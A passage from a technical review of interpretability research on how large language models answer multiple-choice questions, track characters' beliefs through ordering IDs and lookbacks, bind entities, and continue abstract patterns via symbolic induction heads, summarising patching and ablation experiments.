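Unfamiliar labels make the head's queries and keys less distinct. In L40 H62, the keys from altered prompts usually pointed in almost the same direction as the original clusters, and the queries mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with them (1 would mean the same direction). But both lay closer to the average, so the part that distinguishes one label from another was smaller. Attention weights are quite sensitive to this. Suppose the right label's match score exceeds each of the other three by 4. If the head ignores all other tokens, that label gets a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3), or about 0.95. If the distinguishing parts of the query and key each shrink to 70% of their length, the lead falls to 4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 2, and the weight falls to 0.70.

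Lieberum and colleagues offer two explanations. The subspace may contain both a general feature for place in the list and a specific feature for the letter. Or it may contain a single list feature that works best for A, B, C and D because the training text has far more lists labelled that way than lists labelled X, P, B and G. Both explanations fit the results from the altered prompts. Those prompts do make it unlikely that the query simply encodes a token position, such as "attend to token 110", because the paired questions had different lengths and a fixed position from one would usually have missed the labels in the other.

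The team summarised a correct letter head in a few lines of pseudocode. The head reads an item number at each position (the keys) and the correct item's number at the last position (the query). It finds the position where the two match best, looks up the token there (the values), and raises that token's logit.

This is a fair outline of what happens with A, B, C and D, but the term "item number" is misleading. A real item number would be the same whether the second option was labelled B, X or 2. In Chinchilla, the corresponding vector is shorter for random letters and shorter still for numbers. The code also picks a single best match, while the head spreads its attention by degrees, so in the example above the code would leave out a quarter of the attention weight. Lieberum and colleagues expect such details to matter for odd or adversarial inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D.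 They conclude that code-like descriptions may be enough for a rough account of a circuit, but that more precise predictions require the linear algebra itself.

### Is the mess inherent or a result of training?

In the forum discussion of the work by Lieberum and colleagues, one commenter asked whether the untidy feature would become cleaner if the model were trained until its loss stopped falling. Chinchilla's developers used compute-optimal training, which balances model size against the amount of text for a fixed compute budget and leaves a model with room to improve.

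A member of the team thought the mess was mostly inherent. If "third item", "labelled C" and "two wrong options came before" all point to the right answer, there is no reason for a model to rely on only one of them. Limited capacity would also push it to spread its features over many components, however long it trained. The team member acknowledged that representations become cleaner late in training in some experiments on small networks, but thought this would probably also require more varied data. If the second option is always labelled B in the training data, distinguishing "second option" from "labelled B" doesn't help the model.

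Both sides can accept that training shapes the feature. They disagree only about whether more of the same training would make it cleaner.

Shuffling the letters among the options would separate "second" from "labelled B". *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) did this with two much smaller models and plotted the two main directions of the activations at the labels. In Llama 3.2 3B, the activations mostly followed the order of the list. In Qwen3-8B, shuffling rearranged them substantially, which suggests that this model mixes an option's place in the list with its letter's place in the alphabet. If so, the mixture isn't inevitable and varies between models that are both quite capable of the task. The plots involve no intervention, though, so they don't establish which feature either model uses.

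### Smaller models choose a position first and a letter later

The first broad comparison with Chinchilla, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), studied three smaller models, Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. It tested them on MMLU, on HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a text) and on a copying task. In a typical copying question, the model is told that corn is yellow and then asked what colour corn is, so it only has to find the letter for "yellow". Three solved examples usually preceded each question.

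The team wrote versions of each question that differed only in where the correct option appeared. It ran the model on a version with the answer A, replaced the residual stream at the last position after one layer with the residual stream from a version with the answer B, and repeated this for each layer. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, patching before layer 24 generally did not change the answer, though patching at layers 22 and 23 had a small effect on HellaSwag. Patching at layer 24 switched the answer, and the team traced this switch to a single attention head. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 then widened the gap between the chosen letter and the others.

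The same layers mattered on all three tasks, although Olmo's accuracy ranged from 100% on copying to 53.5% on MMLU. The Chinchilla team also reported that largely the same components handle MMLU and a synthetic task. Both models use a sparse set of heads, including some that favour particular letters. However, 13 of Chinchilla's MLPs helped to favour one letter over another, whereas Olmo's MLPs raised all four letters by about the same amount.

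With labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen went through an extra stage in which they gave noticeable probability to A, B, C or D, although none of these appeared in the prompt. They then switched abruptly to the right label, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. Wiegreffe and colleagues found this by applying the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as though the model ended there. Patching confirmed the late switch in Olmo. An activation from a prompt with unusual letters decisively promoted the new letter only from layer 29, compared with layer 24 for ordinary labels.

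Patching between versions that label the options with numbers and versions that use letters, with the correct option in the same place, also pointed to layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model determines the answer's position at layer 24 and the token for it at layer 29. That would fit Chinchilla's partly general feature rather well, because a model could represent "second option" in a form that favours "B" and correct the label afterwards. Neither team tested whether Chinchilla makes such a correction.

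Most models that did well at copying could also use 1, 2, 3 and 4 as labels, so Chinchilla's trouble with numbers is not a general limit of language models. The comparison is a little unfair to Chinchilla, which had no solved examples in the circuit experiments.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also followed Olmo 7B through training. Its accuracy on copying rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, and the gap between the right letter's logit and the others kept growing long after that. Further training therefore sharpens the output, but this is not evidence that the features behind it become cleaner.

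### When the options come before the question

None of these experiments establishes how a model identifies the right option. The forum post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that the model can't do this solely by marking each option as right or wrong on the option's last tokens and later looking for the mark. Attention only runs backwards, so the mark can depend only on the option and the text before it. If a question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't judge the first hand before reading the second. If the question comes after all the options, the model generally can't judge any of them while reading them.

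Large models can nevertheless answer when the options come first. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 98.6% with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. The author then measured the direct effects of attention heads in each order and listed the heads that supplied 80% of the total, and did the same for two 3-billion-parameter Llama models on simpler tasks. For each model, the two lists had the same top heads in the same order, and very few heads appeared on only one list.

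A correct answer feature can't work when the options come first, so the author infers that the models mainly use some other mechanism in both orders. The accuracy figures are solid evidence that another mechanism exists, but the lists of heads are weaker evidence that it dominates when the question comes first. The listed heads write to the output and could be the same however the model found the answer. Heads like Chinchilla's L24 H18 act mainly through later heads, so a difference between the two orders in such heads could easily be missing from the lists. The author acknowledges that indirect effects or shared heads could hide a correct answer feature.

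The choice of cases may also have made the orders look more alike. The author kept only combinations of model and question type with at least 90% accuracy in both orders. On another question type, the same 70B model's accuracy was 80.8% with the question first and 44.4% with the options first, and comparing heads there might have given a different result. The study also covers only the Llama 3 family.

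The other mechanism could resemble Chinchilla's content gatherers. If their query is a compressed form of the question, as Lieberum and colleagues guessed, they could work whether the question comes before or after the options, because the model has read both by the last position.

### Evidence for a correctness mark in small models

Wong and colleagues found good evidence for the rival idea when the question came first. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's activations at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose it. The probes worked well from the middle layers onwards. Probes trained on ARC-Easy also separated right from wrong options perfectly on a colour-copying task, in layers 12–27 of Llama 3.2 3B and layers 20–35 of Qwen3-8B.

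A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the team also intervened on the activations. It made pairs of prompts in which the second prompt swapped either the labels or the texts of two options, changing the correct letter (from A to B, for example). It changed the second prompt's activations at the line breaks after these two options to match the first prompt's along the probe's single direction. The table shows how much of the original letter's logit this restored, where 1 means all of it.

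| What the options exchanged | Match options by | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Label | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Labels | Text | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Texts | Label | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Texts | Text | −0.28 | 0.00 |

Wong and colleagues interpret the direction as a component tied to the label, which may help the model route its choice to the right letter. A simpler possibility is that the direction only represents whether an option is correct. Matching by label would then have large effects because it marks a wrong option as correct, while matching by text would have almost none because the option it marks is already correct. This is roughly the pattern in the table.

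Another signal was readable at a point where it had little effect on the output. Right after the last option, a four-way probe could identify the winning option's position, but not its letter once the team had shuffled the labels. Near the end of the prompt, it could identify the letter but not the position. Patching the probe's subspace right after the last option barely changed the output, and patching had a large effect only at the final open bracket.

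These findings don't contradict the options-first result. A model could mark the options if it has already read the question, and otherwise compare them with the question later. A researcher could measure how much Llama 70B relies on the mark by removing the correctness direction at the ends of the options and comparing the loss of accuracy in the two orders, but neither study did this.

### Select-and-copy heads in Llama 70B

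In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) searched models of up to 72 billion parameters for single attention heads that pick the right option, which they call select-and-copy heads. For each head, they took the dot product of the query at the last position with the key at the line break after each option, and counted the option with the highest score as the head's answer. They left out the rotation that these models apply to queries and keys to encode token positions, so that the score would reflect content more than distance.

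For each benchmark, they chose the best head using 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Each question had two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. The table compares the accuracy of the models' own answers with that of the best head, for base models given no solved examples. CosmosQA tests reading comprehension, and in HaluDialogue the model has to choose the best reply in a conversation.

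| Benchmark | Llama 3 70B, output | Llama 3 70B, best head | Llama 3.1 70B, output | Llama 3.1 70B, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.3% | 74.5% | 72.9% | 75.9% |
| CosmosQA | 82.0% | 87.6% | 88.9% | 91.3% |
| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 82.1% | 69.5% | 85.2% |
| HaluDialogue | 44.3% | 67.8% | 18.9% | 68.7% |

One head out of thousands can match or beat the whole model. Tulchinskii and colleagues conclude that the middle layers contain answers that later layers sometimes override. The gap between the head and the model varies widely, even for two models of the same size. The largest gain, 49.8 points, occurred when the model's own answers were barely better than guessing among six options.

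Much of the gap may come from a preference for certain letters. On Llama 3.1 8B, Tulchinskii and colleagues also tried PriDe, which estimates this preference and corrects the output for it. PriDe raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 38.8% to 63.0%, almost the same as the best head's 63.4%. They object that PriDe is unstable across models and datasets. They didn't include it in their comparison for the 70B models, so it is unclear how much of those gains would remain after this correction.

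Reading a head's score is also not an intervention, so the team tested causation by setting the output of select-and-copy heads to zero in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell to nearly chance. As a control, the team removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads. The ablation removed every head that scored above chance, so it is evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't show that any one head is necessary. The 70B scores in the table make it likely that models of that size have similar heads, but they don't show that the larger models depend on them.

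### Letters in Chinchilla, line ends in Llama

Select-and-copy heads resemble correct letter heads, but they attend to the line break after the right option instead of its letter. In that respect they are closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers, which attend to the last tokens of the option's text. The two differ in depth, though, as the main content gatherers lie between a quarter and a third of the way through Chinchilla, and the most stable select-and-copy heads lie between about 40% and 65% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B.

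In Llama 3.1 8B, scores based on the letters were almost useless without solved examples, though some heads did well on them with five. The failure without examples seems to differ from the Chinchilla results, since Chinchilla's correct letter heads matched their queries to the letters even without examples. Tulchinskii and colleagues, however, describe the failure as consistent with those results.

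Wong and colleagues' experiments gave similar evidence. They exchanged the labels of two options and then copied the whole activation at the line breaks from one prompt to the other, matching options by text. This restored the original letter's logit completely in Llama 3.2 3B (1.02) and partly in Qwen3-8B (0.76). Because the texts and their order were the same in both prompts, the line breaks had presumably stored the labels. Lieberum and colleagues had ruled out a route of this kind in Chinchilla.

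The options-first study found both heads that attend to the correct label and heads that attend to the line break after the correct option in Llama 3 models. It also found counterparts of Chinchilla's single-letter, uniform and amplification heads, and reports that some head types recur across model sizes. The difference from Chinchilla may therefore depend more on the model family or its training than on parameter count.

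## How do 70B and 405B models keep track of who believes what?

Chinchilla's correct letter heads match a query at the end of the prompt with a key earlier in it, and both the query and the key partly encode an option's place in the list. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025, revised 2026), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues found a related kind of matching in Llama 3 70B Instruct when the model reads a short story and answers a question about what a character believes. This matching depends on order much more clearly than Chinchilla's does.

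In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If a model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the right answer is "coffee", but for Bob it is "unknown", because under the prompt's instructions, characters have beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe.

The team wrote its own stories, the CausalToM dataset, because patching needs pairs of texts that differ in one controlled respect. Existing collections rarely allow this. In a story from one of them, a character opens a gate and causes a flood, so the rest of the story no longer makes sense if the gate stays closed. The team made the CausalToM stories by filling a few templates from lists of 103 names, 21 objects and 23 states (such as the drinks). Some versions add sentences about which character can see the other.

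In this simple setup, no container's contents ever change, so a character may not know what a container holds but is never wrong about it. Classic tests of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, depend on a mistaken belief. Without the sentences about who can see whom, answering the question about Carla's cup is mostly a matter of finding the drink that goes with "Carla" and "cup".

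| Model (all instruction-tuned) | Accuracy without visibility sentences | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96% | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88% | 97% |

The team analysed the three models that scored above 80% in both conditions (the last three in the table). Size alone doesn't explain the scores, since the 14B model does about as well as the 70B one. Each patching experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model had answered correctly before any patch.

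### Two lookups for one drink

Llama 3 70B seems to label the important words in the story by their order. Each label, called an ordering ID, marks a word as the first or second of its kind, whatever the word is. "Bob" is the first character, "bottle" the first object and "beer" the first state, while "Carla", "cup" and "coffee" are the second of each kind. The term "ordering ID" comes from earlier work by Dai, Heinzerling and Inui.

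The model then uses these IDs in what the team calls a lookback. It copies the same reference information to an earlier and a later position. The earlier copy, the address, sits beside the payload, the information the model will need later. The later copy is the pointer. The pointer shapes an attention head's query, and the address shapes the key at the earlier position. Because the query and key match, the head copies the payload from that position.

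The proposed algorithm needs two lookbacks to answer the question about Carla's cup:

- The binding lookback finds which state belongs to Carla and the cup. The address at "coffee" consists of the IDs "second character" and "second object", and the payload is the ID "second state". The model brings the IDs of the character and object in the question to the final token, the colon after "Answer", where they act as the pointer. The match delivers "second state" to the colon.
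- The answer lookback turns that ID into a word. "Second state" at the colon is now the pointer, the same ID at "coffee" is the address, and the payload is the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this arrangement because they process the story before the question. An address lets the model find the relevant information once the question arrives, instead of wastefully working out every possible answer in advance.

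The team's pseudocode for this algorithm covers only questions about a character and an object from the same sentence. It has no step that outputs "unknown" when the pointer matches neither address, as happens when the question is about Bob and the cup. The account therefore explains how the model finds a character's belief better than it explains how the model recognises that a character has none.

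### A patch that makes the model answer "beer"

The most persuasive test examines what the final colon contains before the model has retrieved the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues illustrate it with two stories in their conference slides. In the original, given above, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second. In the other, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. Both prompts ask what Carla believes the cup contains, so the unpatched answers are "coffee" and "tea".

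The team ran the model on the original story and, one layer at a time, replaced the residual stream at the colon with the one from the tea story. The effect of each replacement should depend on what information the residual stream holds at the colon in that layer.

| If the colon contains | The patched model should answer |
|---|---|
| The words "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| The answer's ordering ID, "first state" | beer |
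| The answer word itself | tea |

Patching at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", which neither run produces on its own. A failed patch would have left "coffee" and a copied answer would have produced "tea", so "beer" is strong evidence that the patch moved information about where to look for the answer. Patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. The answer lookback seems to take place between layers 52 and 56 of the model's 80 layers.

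This pair of stories can't fully separate order from token position. Both follow the same template, so the first drink appears at nearly the same token in each, and a pointer to that token would also produce "beer". A similar test on less uniform stories makes this explanation unlikely. The team took two unrelated stories from BigToM, a theory-of-mind benchmark, and patched the colon in the same way. When the other story's answer was the first of its two states, patching at layers 33–51 made the model switch to the first state in the original story, for example from "almond milk" to "oat milk". A pointer to a fixed token position would rarely have landed on the right words in an unrelated story.

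### Tracing the binding lookback

To find the addresses, the team used two stories with the same sentences in opposite orders. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with those at the same words in the reversed story. The words stayed the same, but each drink now carried the other's ordering IDs. If the model uses these IDs to find the answer, it should answer a question about Carla, still the second character in the original, with "beer". If the patch moves only the word, the answer should remain "coffee". The model gave the predicted wrong answer most often when the team patched layers 33–38.

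This range is narrower than the account seems to predict. The answer lookback also uses the state's ordering ID at the drink's position. It happens after layer 52, so a swap at layer 45 should still redirect it. The team doesn't discuss the difference. One possible explanation is that by layer 45 the model has also copied the ID to a neighbouring token that the patch doesn't change.

Another experiment tested whether the address and the pointer come from the same source. The team swapped the activations of the characters and objects in the story, so that "Carla" carried the ID "first character". Under the proposed algorithm, this swap alone should barely affect the answer, because the address and the pointer both change and still match. The answer should change only if the activations at the drinks are frozen, so that the address keeps the old IDs while the pointer receives the new ones.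 The model behaved this way when the team patched layers 20–34. The swap's small effect without freezing is evidence that the IDs reach both the address and the pointer, because an account in which they reached only one would not predict it.

The pointer reaches the colon through the words in the question. The team found the character's ID where the question mentions the character and the object's ID where it mentions the object, and both have reached the colon by about layer 34.

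| Layers | Position | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names and objects in the story | Their own ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | "beer" and "coffee" | IDs of the matching character, object and state |
| By 34 | Final colon | IDs of the character and object in the question |
| 34–52 | Final colon | ID of the answer |
| After 56 | Final colon | The answer word |

### How a learned mask picks out the subspace

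Replacing the whole residual stream shows which position and layer hold the information, but not which directions carry it. To find these directions, the team collected activations at the relevant position from 500 samples and used singular value decomposition to get a set of candidates. It then trained a mask that gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1. After training, it rounded each weight to 0, which leaves the direction unchanged, or 1, which swaps it.

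If V contains the chosen directions as columns, W = VVᵀ projects a vector onto their subspace. The patched vector is

h_new = W h_other + (I − W) h_original,

where h_other comes from the other story and I is the identity matrix. For example, suppose there were only three directions, the original vector was (5, 2, 1) and the other vector was (4, −2, 3). A mask that selected only the second direction would give (5, −2, 1).

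Training minimised

loss = −(logit of the predicted answer) + λ × (sum of the mask weights).

The first term rewards directions that produce the answer the algorithm predicts ("beer" in the pointer test), and the second keeps the number of directions small. The team trained each mask on 80 examples and validated it on another 80.

A common concern about learned subspaces is that training may find an unintended way to produce the output. That matters less here because replacing the whole vector also produced "beer". The mask result supports the narrower claim that a low-rank subspace is enough to carry the ordering ID.

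### When one character can see the other

In the stories so far, the characters can't see each other's actions. The team also tested stories with two added sentences, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Here the right answer to what Bob believes the cup contains becomes "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this case. The model forms a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy of this ID stays there as an address, and another goes to the later tokens as a pointer. When the pointer matches the address, the later tokens receive a payload that lets the model use Carla's action when answering questions about Bob.

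The team tested this by patching from stories with the opposite visibility and checking whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink Bob could now know about. Patching the visibility sentence worked at layers 10–23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together did. The team infers that the lookback happens in these layers, where changing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched.

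This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the "beer" test, because a gap would also appear if several layers gradually copied the visibility information forward without any pointer. Halfway through those layers, patching the visibility sentence would miss what the model had already copied, and patching the question would miss what it had yet to copy.

The content of the payload is still a conjecture. To investigate, the team stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, then allowed this attention again one layer at a time. IIA fell, and it stayed low even when the block ended after layer 15, when the characters' ordering IDs are already in place. The team therefore speculates that the sentence retrieves something more, probably the observed character's ordering ID. If so, a question about Bob and the cup could lead to the address for Carla and the cup.

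Two-character stories can't confirm this because Carla is the only person Bob could see, so a payload meaning "Carla" and one meaning "Bob saw the other action" predict the same answers. Three-character stories could distinguish the two, but none of the three models could reliably answer questions about such stories when they included visibility sentences.

### From 70 billion to 405 billion parameters

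The team repeated the CausalToM experiments on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, again with 80 samples per experiment. It ran the 405B model through a shared remote service at reduced numerical precision. When the team swapped whole residual vectors, both models showed the same pattern, including the two stages at the final colon and the gap in the visibility test. The team didn't have enough compute to train masks for either model.

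The missing masks matter fairly little for the binding and answer lookbacks, because a whole-vector swap that produces "beer" is evidence for an ordering pointer in a model of any size. No one has tested whether a low-rank subspace carries that pointer in the 405B model, as it does in the 70B model.

The agreement between the two Llama models is also less surprising than their difference in size suggests, because they come from the same developer and closely related generations. The match with Qwen is better evidence that the mechanism isn't limited to one model family. The Qwen model has 14 billion parameters, so the mechanism doesn't require 70 billion, and in this study it persists at nearly thirty times Qwen's size.

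### The same roles in different subspaces

Llama 3 70B gave similar results on BigToM, which includes mistaken beliefs as well as true ones. The team found the pointer at layers 33–51 and the answer word at the final token after layer 59. Patching the visibility sentence worked up to layer 17, and patching the question worked after layer 26. The team calls this evidence preliminary because the stories didn't allow all the CausalToM experiments.

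In both CausalToM and BigToM, the pointer at the final token encodes which state is the answer, but it does so in substantially different directions, so the subspaces did not carry over from one dataset to the other. The team hopes that knowing such mechanisms will help researchers detect this kind of reasoning inside a model, for example when the model might be deceiving someone. The difference in directions makes that harder, because a detector built on the CausalToM directions could miss the same computation in a different kind of story.

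### Binding IDs in earlier models

The idea that models link words through abstract markers came from research on somewhat smaller models. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) worked mainly with LLaMA 30B and contexts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model gives each name and its country the same binding ID, and that when asked about Bob, it retrieves the country with Bob's ID.

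They found that these IDs behave like vectors added to the activations:

activation at "Thailand" ≈ vector for Thailand + vector for "second pair".

They estimated the difference between the "first pair" and "second pair" vectors by averaging over 500 samples, and added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. This should swap the countries' IDs. Accuracy on the original pairings fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping only the names' IDs had a similar effect. Swapping both sets, so that each name again shared an ID with its country, brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

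Feng and Steinhardt also changed the positions that the model's attention assigns to these activations, without changing the activations. The pairings stayed almost the same even when two names or two countries exchanged positions. This is compatible with ordering IDs, because the order of the text may determine a word's marker when the model reads the word. Afterwards the marker is part of the activation and moves with it.

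The largest model they patched was LLaMA 65B, on a single harder task. The model had to work out that Elizabeth lives in Paris and then use a statement about which colour the person living in Paris likes. Its accuracy was 73–79% without intervention, 24–28% after they exchanged one set of IDs, and 71–77% after they exchanged both. They left this model out of their comparison of model sizes to save compute. Among the smaller Pythia and LLaMA models, the interventions worked better as size increased, so they suggest that representations may become more structured and easier to interpret with scale.

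Models just below 70 billion parameters were therefore already known to use abstract markers. Feng and Steinhardt studied how a model stores the pairing and left most of the retrieval to future work. The Llama 3 70B study adds an account of how the model gets from the stored IDs to the answer, including the stage at which the final token holds "second state" but not yet "coffee". It also describes links between three items and proposes a role for visibility, although Feng and Steinhardt had already tested groups of three in a simpler form.

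Their results also make the mismatch between subspaces less surprising. They replaced the binding vectors in the capitals task with vectors from other tasks, using three pairs, so chance accuracy was about 33%. Vectors from a reworded version of the same task gave 87% accuracy, and those from a task about favourite foods gave 80%. Vectors from short biographies, where each attribute is about a sentence long, gave only 47%. Markers seem to transfer less well the more a text differs from simple one-word pairings, and BigToM's longer, more varied stories fit this pattern.

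Binding IDs are not universal either. In a task that put two labelled options before the question, a 13-billion-parameter model directly stored each option's label at the end of that option's text, much as Llama 3.2 3B seems to do at line breaks.

### Order becomes unreliable in longer lists

Two-character stories may exaggerate how much models rely on order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists of up to 20 groups of linked words. In the two largest, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, the study patched the whole vector at the last token on two tasks. Most of its detailed analysis was on models of 2 and 7 billion parameters.

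Their patches distinguish three ways to retrieve a word. In one original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the other text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. If the patch carries a position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original. If it carries the name "Ann" (their "lexical mechanism"), the model should answer "ale". If it carries a direct pointer to the word "pie" (their "reflexive mechanism"), the model should answer "pie".

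The models relied mainly on position for the first and last groups. In the middle of a 20-group list, position accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, and many of the rest came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms gave sharper signals there. Predictions based on all three mechanisms had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma 2 2B's actual output probabilities, where 1 means identical. Predictions based on position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assigning equal probability to every group. The 70B and 72B models showed the same change between the ends and the middle of the list. Within the Qwen family, position was more effective in larger models.

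The "beer" test shows that order outweighed any lexical signal for "Carla" and "cup", since that signal would have left the answer at "coffee". The test couldn't have revealed a direct pointer to "tea", because the pointer would have had nothing to match in the original story. A story with two characters also has a first and a last group but no middle, which makes it the easiest case for retrieval by order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make the same objection to earlier work, including that of Prakash and colleagues. They found that position becomes less reliable for middle groups as the list grows.

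Prakash and colleagues extended their stories to three characters, three objects and three states. All three models could answer when the stories had no visibility sentences. The team patched only Qwen2.5 14B on these stories and found the same binding and answer lookbacks. This is a mild test, since there is just one middle group. For Llama 70B, the best evidence on longer lists still comes from the simpler tasks of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in which order was only part of the mechanism.

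## Do the heads that continue a pattern in small models reappear at 70B?

Induction heads, some of the best-known components of small language models, continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "ks ixe" and later "ks" again, an induction head raises the logit of "ixe". In the standard account, this takes two heads. The first copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "ixe" holds a record that "ks" came before it. At the second "ks", the induction head's query matches that record, and the head copies "ixe". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) supported this account with ablations in small models, but its evidence for larger models was mostly correlational.

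*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed the circuits for several simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same kinds of components and the same overall algorithms recurred across sizes, although individual heads could change roles during training and larger models tended to have larger circuits. But a 70B model has 25 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study.

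Llama 3.1 70B contains heads with the induction pattern. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the model a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much each head attended from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. The highest scores were around 0.8, where 1 would mean that all of the head's attention went to that token. This test measured only attention and involved no intervention. The team's main experiments concern patterns that ordinary induction heads can't continue, because the tokens never recur from one example to the next.

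### A rule that applies to any tokens

Each prompt contains two complete examples and an unfinished third. In one prompt, the examples are "iac^ilege^iac" and "ptest^yi^ptest", and the third line is "ks^ixe^". These follow the ABA rule, in which the third item repeats the first, so the answer is "ks". Under the ABB rule, the third item repeats the second, and the answer would be "ixe". The team drew the tokens at random, so what the model learned about particular words in training doesn't help. Llama 3.1 70B answered 95% of 2,000 such prompts correctly.

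Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages, each with its own attention heads:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the items within an example. At the second "iac", they record that this item plays the role of A, whatever token it happens to be.
- Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, work at the final "^". They look back at how the earlier examples ended and predict that the next item is an A.
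- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that plays the role of A in the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

The last stage needs a link between each role and its token. The team assumes the model stores this link in a form much like Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs.

### One prompt pair for roles and another for tokens

To find heads that carry roles, the team needed two prompts with the same answer but different rules. It took the ABA prompt above and swapped the first two items of every line. The first example became "ilege^iac^iac", which follows ABB, and the last line became "ixe^ks^". The answer is still "ks", and each example still ends in the same token, so a patch that only copied the answer token would change nothing. If the patch moved the role instead, the model should apply ABB to "ks^ixe^" and answer "ixe", which neither run produces without the patch.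 The "beer" test in the belief study uses the same idea.

The team looked for heads that carry tokens by keeping the rule and swapping only the last two items, so that the two prompts had different answers.

| Type of head | What differs between the prompts | Where the team patched |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | The rule | Third item of each example |
| Symbolic induction | The rule | Final "^" |
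| Retrieval | The order of the last two tokens | Final "^" |

The score is the change in a logit difference:

s = (patched logit of "ixe" − patched logit of "ks") − (original logit of "ixe" − original logit of "ks").

Suppose the original logits are 16 for "ks" and 13 for "ixe", so the difference ("ixe" minus "ks") is −3. If patching one head changes them to 15.6 and 13.4, the difference rises to −2.2 and the head scores 0.8. A positive score means that patching the head pushed the model towards the predicted answer, "ixe", but the model may still answer "ks", as it does here.

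The team also ran each test with ABA and ABB swapped and averaged the results. This matters for the symbolic induction test because the order of the last two tokens differs between its prompts. A head that copied the first of those tokens whatever the rule would score positive in one version and negative in the other, and the scores would roughly cancel.

With thousands of heads, some will score above zero by chance. To set a threshold, the team randomly exchanged the patched and unpatched values 5,000 times and recorded the highest head score in each shuffle. A head counted as significant only if it scored higher than the best head in 95% of the shuffles.

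### What the patches and ablations found

The team first patched whole layers of Llama 3.1 70B. Patches between prompts with different rules had an effect in early layers at the third items, then in intermediate layers at the final "^". Patches between prompts with different answers had an effect in later layers, also at the final "^". Tests of single heads showed the same order. Few heads were significant. In a later run with ten examples, at most about 35 of each type were significant out of 5,120.

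The heads' attention patterns fit their proposed roles. Symbol abstraction heads attend from the third item to whichever earlier item it repeats. From the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads attend to the third items of the examples, and retrieval heads attend to the token the model is about to output. The first two patterns were sharper in the second example than in the first.

For the ablations, Yang and colleagues removed heads in order of their score for one stage, starting with the highest, until none were left in the model. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result. This is good evidence that the task depends on each of the three groups, though it doesn't show that any individual head is necessary.

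The team also calls the heads sufficient, but in a weaker sense than for the GPT-2 small circuit. That circuit preserved most of the logit difference when all other heads were ablated. In Llama, "sufficient" means that patching the heads moves the output in the predicted direction. The team didn't test how well the model performs with only the three groups intact, or whether removing them also damages unrelated abilities.

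### Are these symbols or positions?

Yang and colleagues argue that the model processes symbols, which they take as evidence that language models do more than imitate statistical patterns. If the model does process symbols, the heads' outputs should depend on an item's role and not on its token. To test this, the team measured how similar the outputs were across many prompts and correlated those similarities with the ones each hypothesis predicts.

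| Output of | Correlation with role pattern | Correlation with token pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

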